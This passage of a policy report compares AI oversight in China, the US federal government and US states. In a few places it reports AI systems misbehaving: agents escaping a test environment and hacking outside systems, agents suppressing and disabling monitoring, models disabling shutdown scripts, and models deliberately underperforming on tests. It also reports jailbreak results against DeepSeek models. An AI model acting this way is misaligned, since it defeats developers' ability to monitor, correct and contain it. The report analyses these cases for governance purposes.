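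The best-known case involved ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and one of China's largest AI developers. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that three of its products had failed to label AI-generated content effectively: the video editor Jianying (sold abroad as CapCut), the character app Maoxiang, and the image and video generator Jimeng. The authorities summoned the operators, according to *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026). Reuters reported that the authorities also ordered them to fix the problem, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible, but gave no details. The CAC announced no fine and did not remove the apps.

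Alongside individual cases, the CAC runs campaigns in which every local office pursues the same problems for several months. The campaign that began in April 2026 gave high priority to models that had skipped filing or registration. By early July officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and had taken down nine open-source datasets, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The equivalent phase of the 2025 campaign dealt with about 3,500 products. Huawei's app store also began to check filings, which makes an unfiled app harder to distribute.

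The second phase of the 2026 campaign targeted content. Officials and platforms removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and some 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). Its examples include fake disaster footage, sexualised images of celebrities and AI parodies of classic novels such as *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. The figures are the regulator's own counts of what it removed, so they don't measure the share of breaches it missed. They are still evidence that China can find visible offences on a large scale, partly because the platforms do much of the searching.

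In September the CAC published a set of model cases. A Sichuan company had run a small app inside WeChat that generated text and pictures without labels or a proper security assessment, and regulators made it take the app offline. A Jiangsu company had run two websites that passed users' questions to several large models, also without an assessment. Regulators warned the company, ordered it to correct the problem and told it to deal strictly with the people responsible. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) gives neither company's full name, which spares them much of the damage to their reputation.

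Published fines are rare and small. Authorities in Quanzhou fined one company 150,000 yuan (about $21,000) and confiscated its gains, according to the OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025). The company was not an AI developer but had used AI to impersonate a well-known businessman in its marketing. The 2023 measures contain no fines, so regulators have to impose them under other statutes, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law. That law's maximum fine rose to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) in January 2026, as Mills notes, which is about five minutes of Alibaba's revenue.

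### Why small fines are enough

By the simple deterrence arithmetic, such penalties alone are not enough to deter a company of Alibaba's size. It complies because the authorities that impose them, or colleagues elsewhere in the state, also control many things it needs. The CAC can delay its next filing or tell app stores to drop its products. Securities regulators can stop it from selling shares. Ministries and state-owned companies can buy from someone else, and the police can stop its founder from boarding a plane. Officials rarely have to prove a specific breach to a court before using these powers, and few companies sue them afterwards.

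Chinese executives know from Ant Group's experience that regulators can act against a company without a court ruling. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ant, the payments and lending company he controlled, was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the next day, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing. No court had found that Ant had broken a law. The company later reorganised itself under the central bank's supervision, Ma gave up control, and in 2023 regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.12 billion yuan.

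In April 2021 China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for making merchants sell exclusively on its platform. The investigation had lasted less than four months, and Alibaba accepted the decision the same day. As a share of sales, the penalty resembles those in European law. But courts can take years to rule on Ireland's fines against technology companies, whereas Alibaba had little prospect of winning by delay.

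Didi, a ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021 although the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had urged it to check its data security first. On 2 July the CAC opened a review and stopped Didi from signing up new users, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the app. The ban on new users lasted about 18 months. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and in July the CAC fined it 8.03 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and its two top executives a million yuan each. Didi could not have paid to avoid the ban, which began a year before the fine.

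The crackdown also cost Chinese technology companies more than a trillion dollars in market value, and private investment in start-ups fell. By 2023 senior officials were courting the same companies, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting of entrepreneurs.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar at the University of Southern California, explains these swings in *High Wire* (2024). In her account, the top leadership has enormous power but limited attention, and depends on agencies below it for information. While growth is the priority, agencies hesitate to act against companies the leaders favour. The companies lobby, and bad news is slow to reach the leadership, so problems accumulate. Then something alarms the leadership, as Ma's speech and Ant's lending did. The agencies now have strong incentives to show loyalty and to expand their authority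 at one another's expense, and courts do little to restrain them. They go too far, markets fall, and the leadership eventually signals a retreat, which the agencies follow just as quickly.

This account fits the record better than one of steady authoritarian control. For AI, it means that a Chinese developer has less to fear from the published penalty than from a change in the government's attitude, whose timing it can only guess. This uncertainty makes companies eager to please on matters that officials visibly care about, but gives them much less reason to invest in a precaution that nobody in power has mentioned. Zhang has argued elsewhere that AI is in the lenient part of the cycle, because the state is strict about information but wants the industry to grow, and is itself an investor and a customer.

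### Chips, staff and the sale of Manus

The state also directs AI companies on matters unrelated to chatbots, including whose chips they buy. In September 2025 the CAC told large companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, the Financial Times reported. When the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its much stronger H200 in China, the Chinese government again controlled the purchases. Press reports in January 2026 said that customs officers had first turned the chips away, and that officials then approved several hundred thousand for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, with conditions. Chinese developers wanted these chips so much that a smuggling trade had developed to evade American export controls. But the largest companies still waited for permission from their own government, which wants them to support Chinese chip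 designers.

Chinese officials can also put pressure on AI companies through their founders and staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI founders and researchers not to travel to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had handed in their passports. These instructions are informal, so there is no published rule that anyone could challenge.

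Meta's purchase of Manus tested how far China's control reaches. Manus makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for users. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China. After raising $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, it closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and reincorporated in Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought the company in December 2025 for about $2 billion, in what was formally an American company's acquisition of a Singaporean one.

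The Chinese authorities investigated the deal anyway, and the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that they had barred two of the founders from leaving China during the review. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the deal. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Manus told users that it would delete some data created since the takeover (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*).

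The founders had regained control by September, but who would own the shares remained unsettled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions discussions that could make Tencent the largest shareholder. The order therefore succeeded against one of the world's richest companies and a start-up that had deliberately left China. The founders' presence in China must have mattered, and Meta also had revenue to lose, since advertisers based in China brought it about $18 billion in 2024. The same order from a state without such leverage might have had no effect.

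China intervened in all three cases to keep technology and talent in the country and reduce its dependence on American suppliers, not in response to an unsafe model. The cases are good evidence of what the state can make AI companies do, but weak evidence that it will use the same force over safety.

### What the rules leave out

The 2023 measures apply to services for the public in China and expressly exempt companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A developer can therefore train a model, test it and run it internally for research without filing anything. The incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment began during this kind of internal work. If a Chinese company's agents did the same, other Chinese laws, including those on hacking, would apply, but only after the damage was done.

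Open-weight releases also fit the system badly, because filing applies to a service whose operator can correct its answers or shut it down. When DeepSeek or Alibaba publishes a model's weights, people abroad can run it without the filters that the chatbot in China uses. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested downloaded DeepSeek models in 2025. When it used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre belongs to a rival government and has an interest in the result, but other testers have also found DeepSeek's safeguards easy to defeat. DeepSeek's chatbot in China is known for being careful about politics, so the company has clearly put more effort into the behaviour that its regulator checks.

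Local enforcement creates a conflict of interest, because the offices that screen filings and inspect companies belong to provinces and cities that compete to attract AI firms and depend on them for jobs and tax revenue. During the 2026 campaign, according to Xinhua, Zhejiang's office gave its major platforms individual consultations to help them comply. Such help is sensible at the base of the enforcement pyramid, but it may also become a way of protecting local companies, especially in Zhejiang, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based. The pressure to escalate usually comes from Beijing and, in Zhang's account, comes late.

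### Framework 3.0

Chinese officials have started to pay more attention to dangers other than content. On 14 September 2026 TC260 published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third version in three years, written under the CAC's guidance. The framework warns that AI shows signs of accelerating its own improvement, and that people could become unable to foresee or control how fast and in what direction the technology develops. It also calls for agreed principles on catastrophic risks.

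It describes specific risks, including models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately performed worse after recognising a test, and models that broke out of isolation to improve their scores and intruded into real outside systems. The last example closely matches the OpenAI incident. It also notes that users can remove the safeguards from open-source models and that developers can't repair every copy. A large new appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents, and a section of guidelines addresses research and development, which the filing system does not cover.

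In a broadcast interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, called the framework guidance without compulsory force, but said regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. His interviewer pointed out that the framework also prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open-source models, but a prohibition in a guidance document carries no penalty.

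TC260's 2024 document on chatbot tests was also formally optional, but provincial offices expected companies to meet it when they filed, so in practice no company could launch without doing so. The CAC could similarly enforce the new framework by adding tests for dangerous capabilities or runaway agents to the filing requirements. Until it does, a company that ignores the framework's advice on loss of control risks only official displeasure.

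### Obedience on content and control of capabilities

China is the best evidence that a government can regulate rich, fast-moving AI companies and require approval before release. More than a thousand services have gone through official testing, and regulators approve about two a day. ByteDance, whose apps reach hundreds of millions of people, submits to a regulator over missing labels, and Apple files as other companies do. The rules have not visibly crippled the industry, since Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models in the world.

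The usual reply is that China has solved an easier problem. An inspector can check content by typing a question and reading the answer, and millions of users do the same in ordinary use. Checking whether a model can help build a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, requires specialists, time and access to the developer's systems. Failures may go unnoticed until they are serious. The state has also long been strongly interested in controlling speech and has built a bureaucracy to do it, but it wants its companies to catch up with American ones on capabilities.

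The reply is right that detection and proof would be as hard for the CAC as for a regulator in California, but it is less convincing about sanctions. The Ant, Didi and Manus cases suggest that Beijing could stop a Chinese company within days, without a new statute, if it decided that a model was too dangerous to train or publish. But Beijing has not made such a decision, and it lacks a reliable way of knowing when to make one.

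Other governments can copy only part of China's system. A democracy could adopt the filing requirement, standard tests and public register, which are ordinary administrative tools, and add a right of appeal. But the threats behind them, such as halting a share sale after a critical speech or keeping founders in the country during a merger review, work because companies have no independent court to turn to. The government also uses the same powers to silence critics and censor chatbots' answers.

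## The US federal government: pledges, audits and contracts

No federal law requires an American developer to get approval before it trains or releases a model. The government can cancel a company's contracts or prosecute it for ordinary crimes, but Congress has never passed a statute on how frontier developers should manage the risks of their models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposes such a statute and Congress is at an impasse. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president has praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Federal control of a developer therefore depends mostly on what the developer has agreed to.

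### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of controls. The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

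| Layer | What the company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use; keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
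| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the teams and auditors | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalty. A company that breaks its pledge by having no auditor on 1 January will not be breaking the law.

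The deadlines still help, because outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. They will find it much harder to judge the audit, because the auditor will assess controls that the company designed, before the industry has agreed on which controls are adequate. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to work on standards. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers sends the findings to the government or the public. The Accord may therefore help a company detect its own failures, but it leaves the company to decide what to do about them.

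Microsoft and Amazon, which build models and rent out compute, did not sign the Accord. Anthropic did, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The Accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations" but commits nobody to them.

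### What earlier pledges were worth

The Accord is the second set of promises that AI companies have made at the White House. The first came in July 2023, when seven companies agreed to eight commitments under President Biden. Nine more joined later. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights from theft, and developing ways to mark AI-generated content.

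*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of them scored zero on this, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50%.

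A company could score zero even if it protected its weights, because security teams have good reasons not to disclose their methods. The scores are better evidence of whether anyone could verify the promises, and almost nobody could for weight security. The scores also date from an earlier generation of models and a different administration, but the Accord has the same verification problem because it does not require a company to publish what its auditor finds.

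Anthropic's own pledge shows that a company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes hard to keep. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that stopping alone would achieve little if its competitors carried on. That may well be true, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge. In November, however, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks. Anthropic chose the delay and its length itself, and no outsider could have required either.

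### When a broken promise becomes deception

A voluntary promise can become legally enforceable if customers rely on it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. It has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them, but it does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

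If a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one without that test, the FTC can investigate and seek an order that forbids the company to mislead customers again. A first offence of this kind usually brings no fine, but breaching the order does. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the order, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year. The penalty was large enough for investors to notice, but it took seven years and a second round of violations.

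AI safety pledges are harder to enforce in this way because many are vague. A company that promised to "aim" to hold a board meeting by a certain date can miss it without having deceived anyone. A company can also withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment, and customers then have no false statement to complain about. Lawyers can similarly protect a company from its investors by disclosing risks in advance. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so a shareholder would struggle to claim later that the company had not disclosed them.

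The FTC must also be willing to bring the case. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC. State attorneys general have similar powers, and California is already using its own against OpenAI.

### Outside assessors and bank examiners

Two developers have gone further than the Accord by letting outsiders work inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. METR is a non-profit that studies how well AI models can act on their own. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was admitting METR and three others: Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, a non-profit that builds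 tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a start-up that studies models' internal workings.

The developer invites an assessor of its choice, and the two negotiate what the assessor may examine. At Anthropic, METR's six staff can see much of what an employee sees, while other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. At OpenAI, each assessor works within an agreed scope. The scope can matter a great deal, as it did in the investigation of the Hugging Face hack.

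The assessor then looks for problems, for example by testing a model or reading internal records, and writes a report. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, although the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Some redaction is reasonable, since a report could otherwise reveal trade secrets or explain how to defeat a safeguard. A delay can do more damage, because a warning about a model is much less useful after the model has been released.

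Money can compromise an assessor as well. METR has traditionally relied on donations and refused payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Goodfire sells its technology commercially and counts Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, among its investors. Under the Accord, each company will presumably pay the auditor it hires, an arrangement that caused trouble in corporate accounting. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress stopped auditors of public companies from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect those auditors, but AI auditors have no such supervisor.

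Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners. The daily work may be similar, but the legal position is very different.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Examiners at a large US bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | The company's consent | The company's consent | Federal statute |
| What they can see | Roughly what an employee can | Whatever the agreed scope covers | The bank's records generally |
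| Who controls the findings | METR, subject to narrow redactions | The assessor, subject to redactions and requests for delay | The regulator, which normally keeps them secret |
| What follows a bad finding | Publicity | Publicity | Publicity is rare, but the regulator can issue binding orders |

Banks also pay for much of their own supervision through fees, but the regulator sets the fees and chooses the examiner, and lying to an examiner is a crime. A developer, by contrast, can end its arrangement with an assessor, and has more reason to do so as the assessor becomes more critical.

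One advantage METR has over a bank examiner is that it can tell the public what it found. Publicity could embarrass a developer into fixing a fault, and expelling METR after a critical report would also be embarrassing. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had warnings on file for months that depositors knew nothing about. But publicity works only on a company that cares about it, and the developers that most need watching are probably among those that have let nobody in.

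### Testing before release

The federal government tests some frontier models before the public can use them, but only if the developer agrees. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which then had a different name, access to major models before and after release. CAISI can report a problem to the developer, but it has no statutory power to demand access to a model or delay its release.

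This can work well when the company and the tester want the same thing. OpenAI says that in 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that the company fixed them within one business day. OpenAI had its own reason to fix them, since no developer wants its product hijacked. The arrangement would be under much more strain if CAISI found that a model needed three more months of safety work, because the developer could release it anyway.

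### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government has more leverage over a company that sells to it. The best test of this so far is a dispute in which the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) pressed a developer to loosen its restrictions.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

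Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and the company believed existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said the department had other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and that none of them would "hold any veto power" over it. An elected government normally decides, within the law, how to fight, but a supplier is normally free to decide what it sells, and the department could have bought from someone else.

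At a meeting on 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to it.

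Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work. In March the department formally designated Anthropic a risk and ordered its products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

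The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of the contract, which was worth $200 million to a company valued at close to $1 trillion. Anthropic depends on large cloud companies for its compute, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all defence contractors. A government that could order them to drop a customer could stop almost any American developer from training models, without needing an AI statute or proof that a model was unsafe.

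Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled provisionally for the company in March, then ruled for it on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and exceeded its powers under the first statute. The government's official justification was a four-page memorandum that came after two of the three actions it covered, and the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than comparable models. Lin wrote that the department could choose another vendor but could not use national security as a "blank check" to punish critics. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

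The second case concerned a 2018 procurement security law, which the department had used instead of ordinary procurement channels, as the administrative law blog Notice & Comment explained. The case went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 25 September, it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

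The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling forbids the wider punishment. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes any American company to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would rehear the case. The full court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

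The dispute makes federal purchasing power look like a faster tool than it did before, but a less reliable one. Officials moved against a leading developer within days, faster than any regulator that relies on fines. But months later Anthropic had still not accepted the terms, and a judge had struck down the measure that could have crippled the company. Chinese courts would probably not have protected Alibaba in the same way.

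The government can use the same powers to make companies more careful. A future administration could refuse to buy from any developer that had not passed an outside audit, and Lin's ruling would not prevent this. In 2023, Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required developers to report large training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked it in January 2025. Because each president decides how to use contracts and emergency powers, developers can't treat them as stable safety rules.

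### Criminal law

Criminal law applies to AI developers even if they refuse government contracts. In November 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026). On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies that develop or use AI.

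An American company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work and at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors have wide discretion over whether to charge the company and consider how seriously it tried to prevent the offence. AI agents complicate this because many crimes require intent. The main federal hacking statute, for instance, covers people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. If an agent breaks in and nobody told it to, a prosecutor has to find a person who had the required intent.

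The nine-page memo does not remove this difficulty. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that unplanned AI behaviour does not create criminal liability by itself. Prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the truth about a probable crime. Internal warnings can be important evidence of this. Basu noted a September report in the New York Times that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But ignoring a warning may only be careless, and carelessness is usually not enough for a criminal conviction.

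Companies will have to explain what their AI is authorised to do, how they track risks and how managers learn of incidents. They can expect credit for detecting a problem early and reporting it, even if their precautions failed, but little for merely instructing their agents to "follow the law".

The memo also gives the Accord a little indirect force by citing its call for rigorous internal controls. A company that promised an outside auditor and never hired one would have trouble persuading a prosecutor that it took compliance seriously. But this matters only once a crime is suspected, and training a dangerous model with poor safeguards is not a federal crime if nothing goes wrong. The department wrote that it would not be a "general regulator" of AI and that the guidance creates no new legal obligations.

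### Proposals for mandatory review

Several proposals would replace agreement with a legal duty. In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit their most advanced models to a federal testing programme before release. Developers that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A company with $20 billion in annual sales takes in about $55 million a day, so it might decide to pay. The ban on release would matter more than the penalty if a court enforced it.

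The bill has not become law, and neither has the broader federal bill that OpenAI and Anthropic support. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Amodei's November essay proposes a stricter system for frontier developers, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The power to block training departs most from current policy, because testing before release comes too late if a model escapes its developer's control during internal work.

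Supporters can point to Anthropic's abandoned pledge. If each company fears that pausing alone will only help its rivals, a rule that binds them all could let them pause, as each says it would prefer. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants legal liability as well as regulation, to change "the race dynamics" that make developers take risks the public bears.

Opponents reply that the largest developers have their own reasons to ask for regulation. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, a December Axios report. Compulsory audits and long waits would be easier for Anthropic to bear than for a new competitor, although a law could exempt small developers. Others doubt that officials could do the job. Trump has said that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House,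 said that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier congressional task force. Lack of expertise is a real constraint, but banking regulators hired examiners when they faced the same problem.

The Pentagon dispute suggests a more difficult objection, which is that an official with the power to block a training run on safety grounds could also threaten to block one because a company had criticised the president or refused a military contract. A law granting this power would need published criteria, written reasons and quick access to a court, but these safeguards would slow the regulator down in an emergency. Democrats will control the new Congress and may be more willing to accept that trade-off, but they would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

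## US states: disclosure laws and lawsuits

Three states have passed laws on frontier models, but Congress has not. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and let the state sue those that did not. Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice, and their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The state's second attempt, SB 53, follows that approach and took effect on 1 January 2026.

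### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later rounds of training. That is about 16 times the compute needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly a month's work for 100,000 H100 chips. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it counts as a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

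| Duty | Who has it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Review it every year; publish important changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the day of release |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use | Large frontier developers | Normally every three months |
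| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | Large frontier developers | Permanently |

SB 53 requires a company's framework to explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, whether it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. The framework must also cover models used only by the company's own staff, including the risk that such a model evades oversight. SB 53 therefore covers internal work that China's filing system leaves out. A company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must give its reasons and keep the full text for five years.

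Incident reports and the summaries on internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. The law recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
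- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The hack of Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the last category could have applied. A later discovery at OpenAI seems to fit that category better. According to Boone's account of California's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that it had found that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. But even this discovery would require a report only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgment first.

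Employees may be the only people who can contradict such a judgment. SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or their managers. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, although much of what could go wrong at a frontier developer is dangerous but legal.

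Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only from large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a model above the compute threshold and fail to report an incident without risking a penalty under the law.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

Apart from these procedures, a company largely writes its own rules under SB 53. It decides which tests to run and what results would stop a release, and the law penalises it for breaking its own framework. Supporters argue that developers know far more than legislators about their models, and that a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. AEI calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure also gives legislators evidence for better rules later. The Carnegie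 report by Ziosi and colleagues describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave society exposed.

However, a company can protect itself by promising very little. Suppose one company writes that it will test every model for help with biological weapons at least two weeks before release, and will not release a model that scores above a stated limit. Another writes that it will take appropriate steps to assess biological risks. A prosecutor could prove a breach of the first promise from the test results and the dates of testing and release, but would need expert witnesses to prove a breach of the second, and might still lose. The more careful company has therefore taken on more legal risk. It can reduce that risk by weakening its framework, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason.

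*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over the wording of OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI had rated the hacking ability of GPT-5.3-Codex as "high", and the Midas Project complained that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to instructions. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A company can thus write an unclear rule, choose the reading that suits it, and assess for itself whether the rule applies.

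Even a clear promise is hard to enforce if nobody checks it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter regulation, but the record so far supports its objection. A watchdog group raised the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and Hugging Face detected the July break-in.

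### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same basic design as SB 53. The main differences are that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and Illinois requires outside evaluation.

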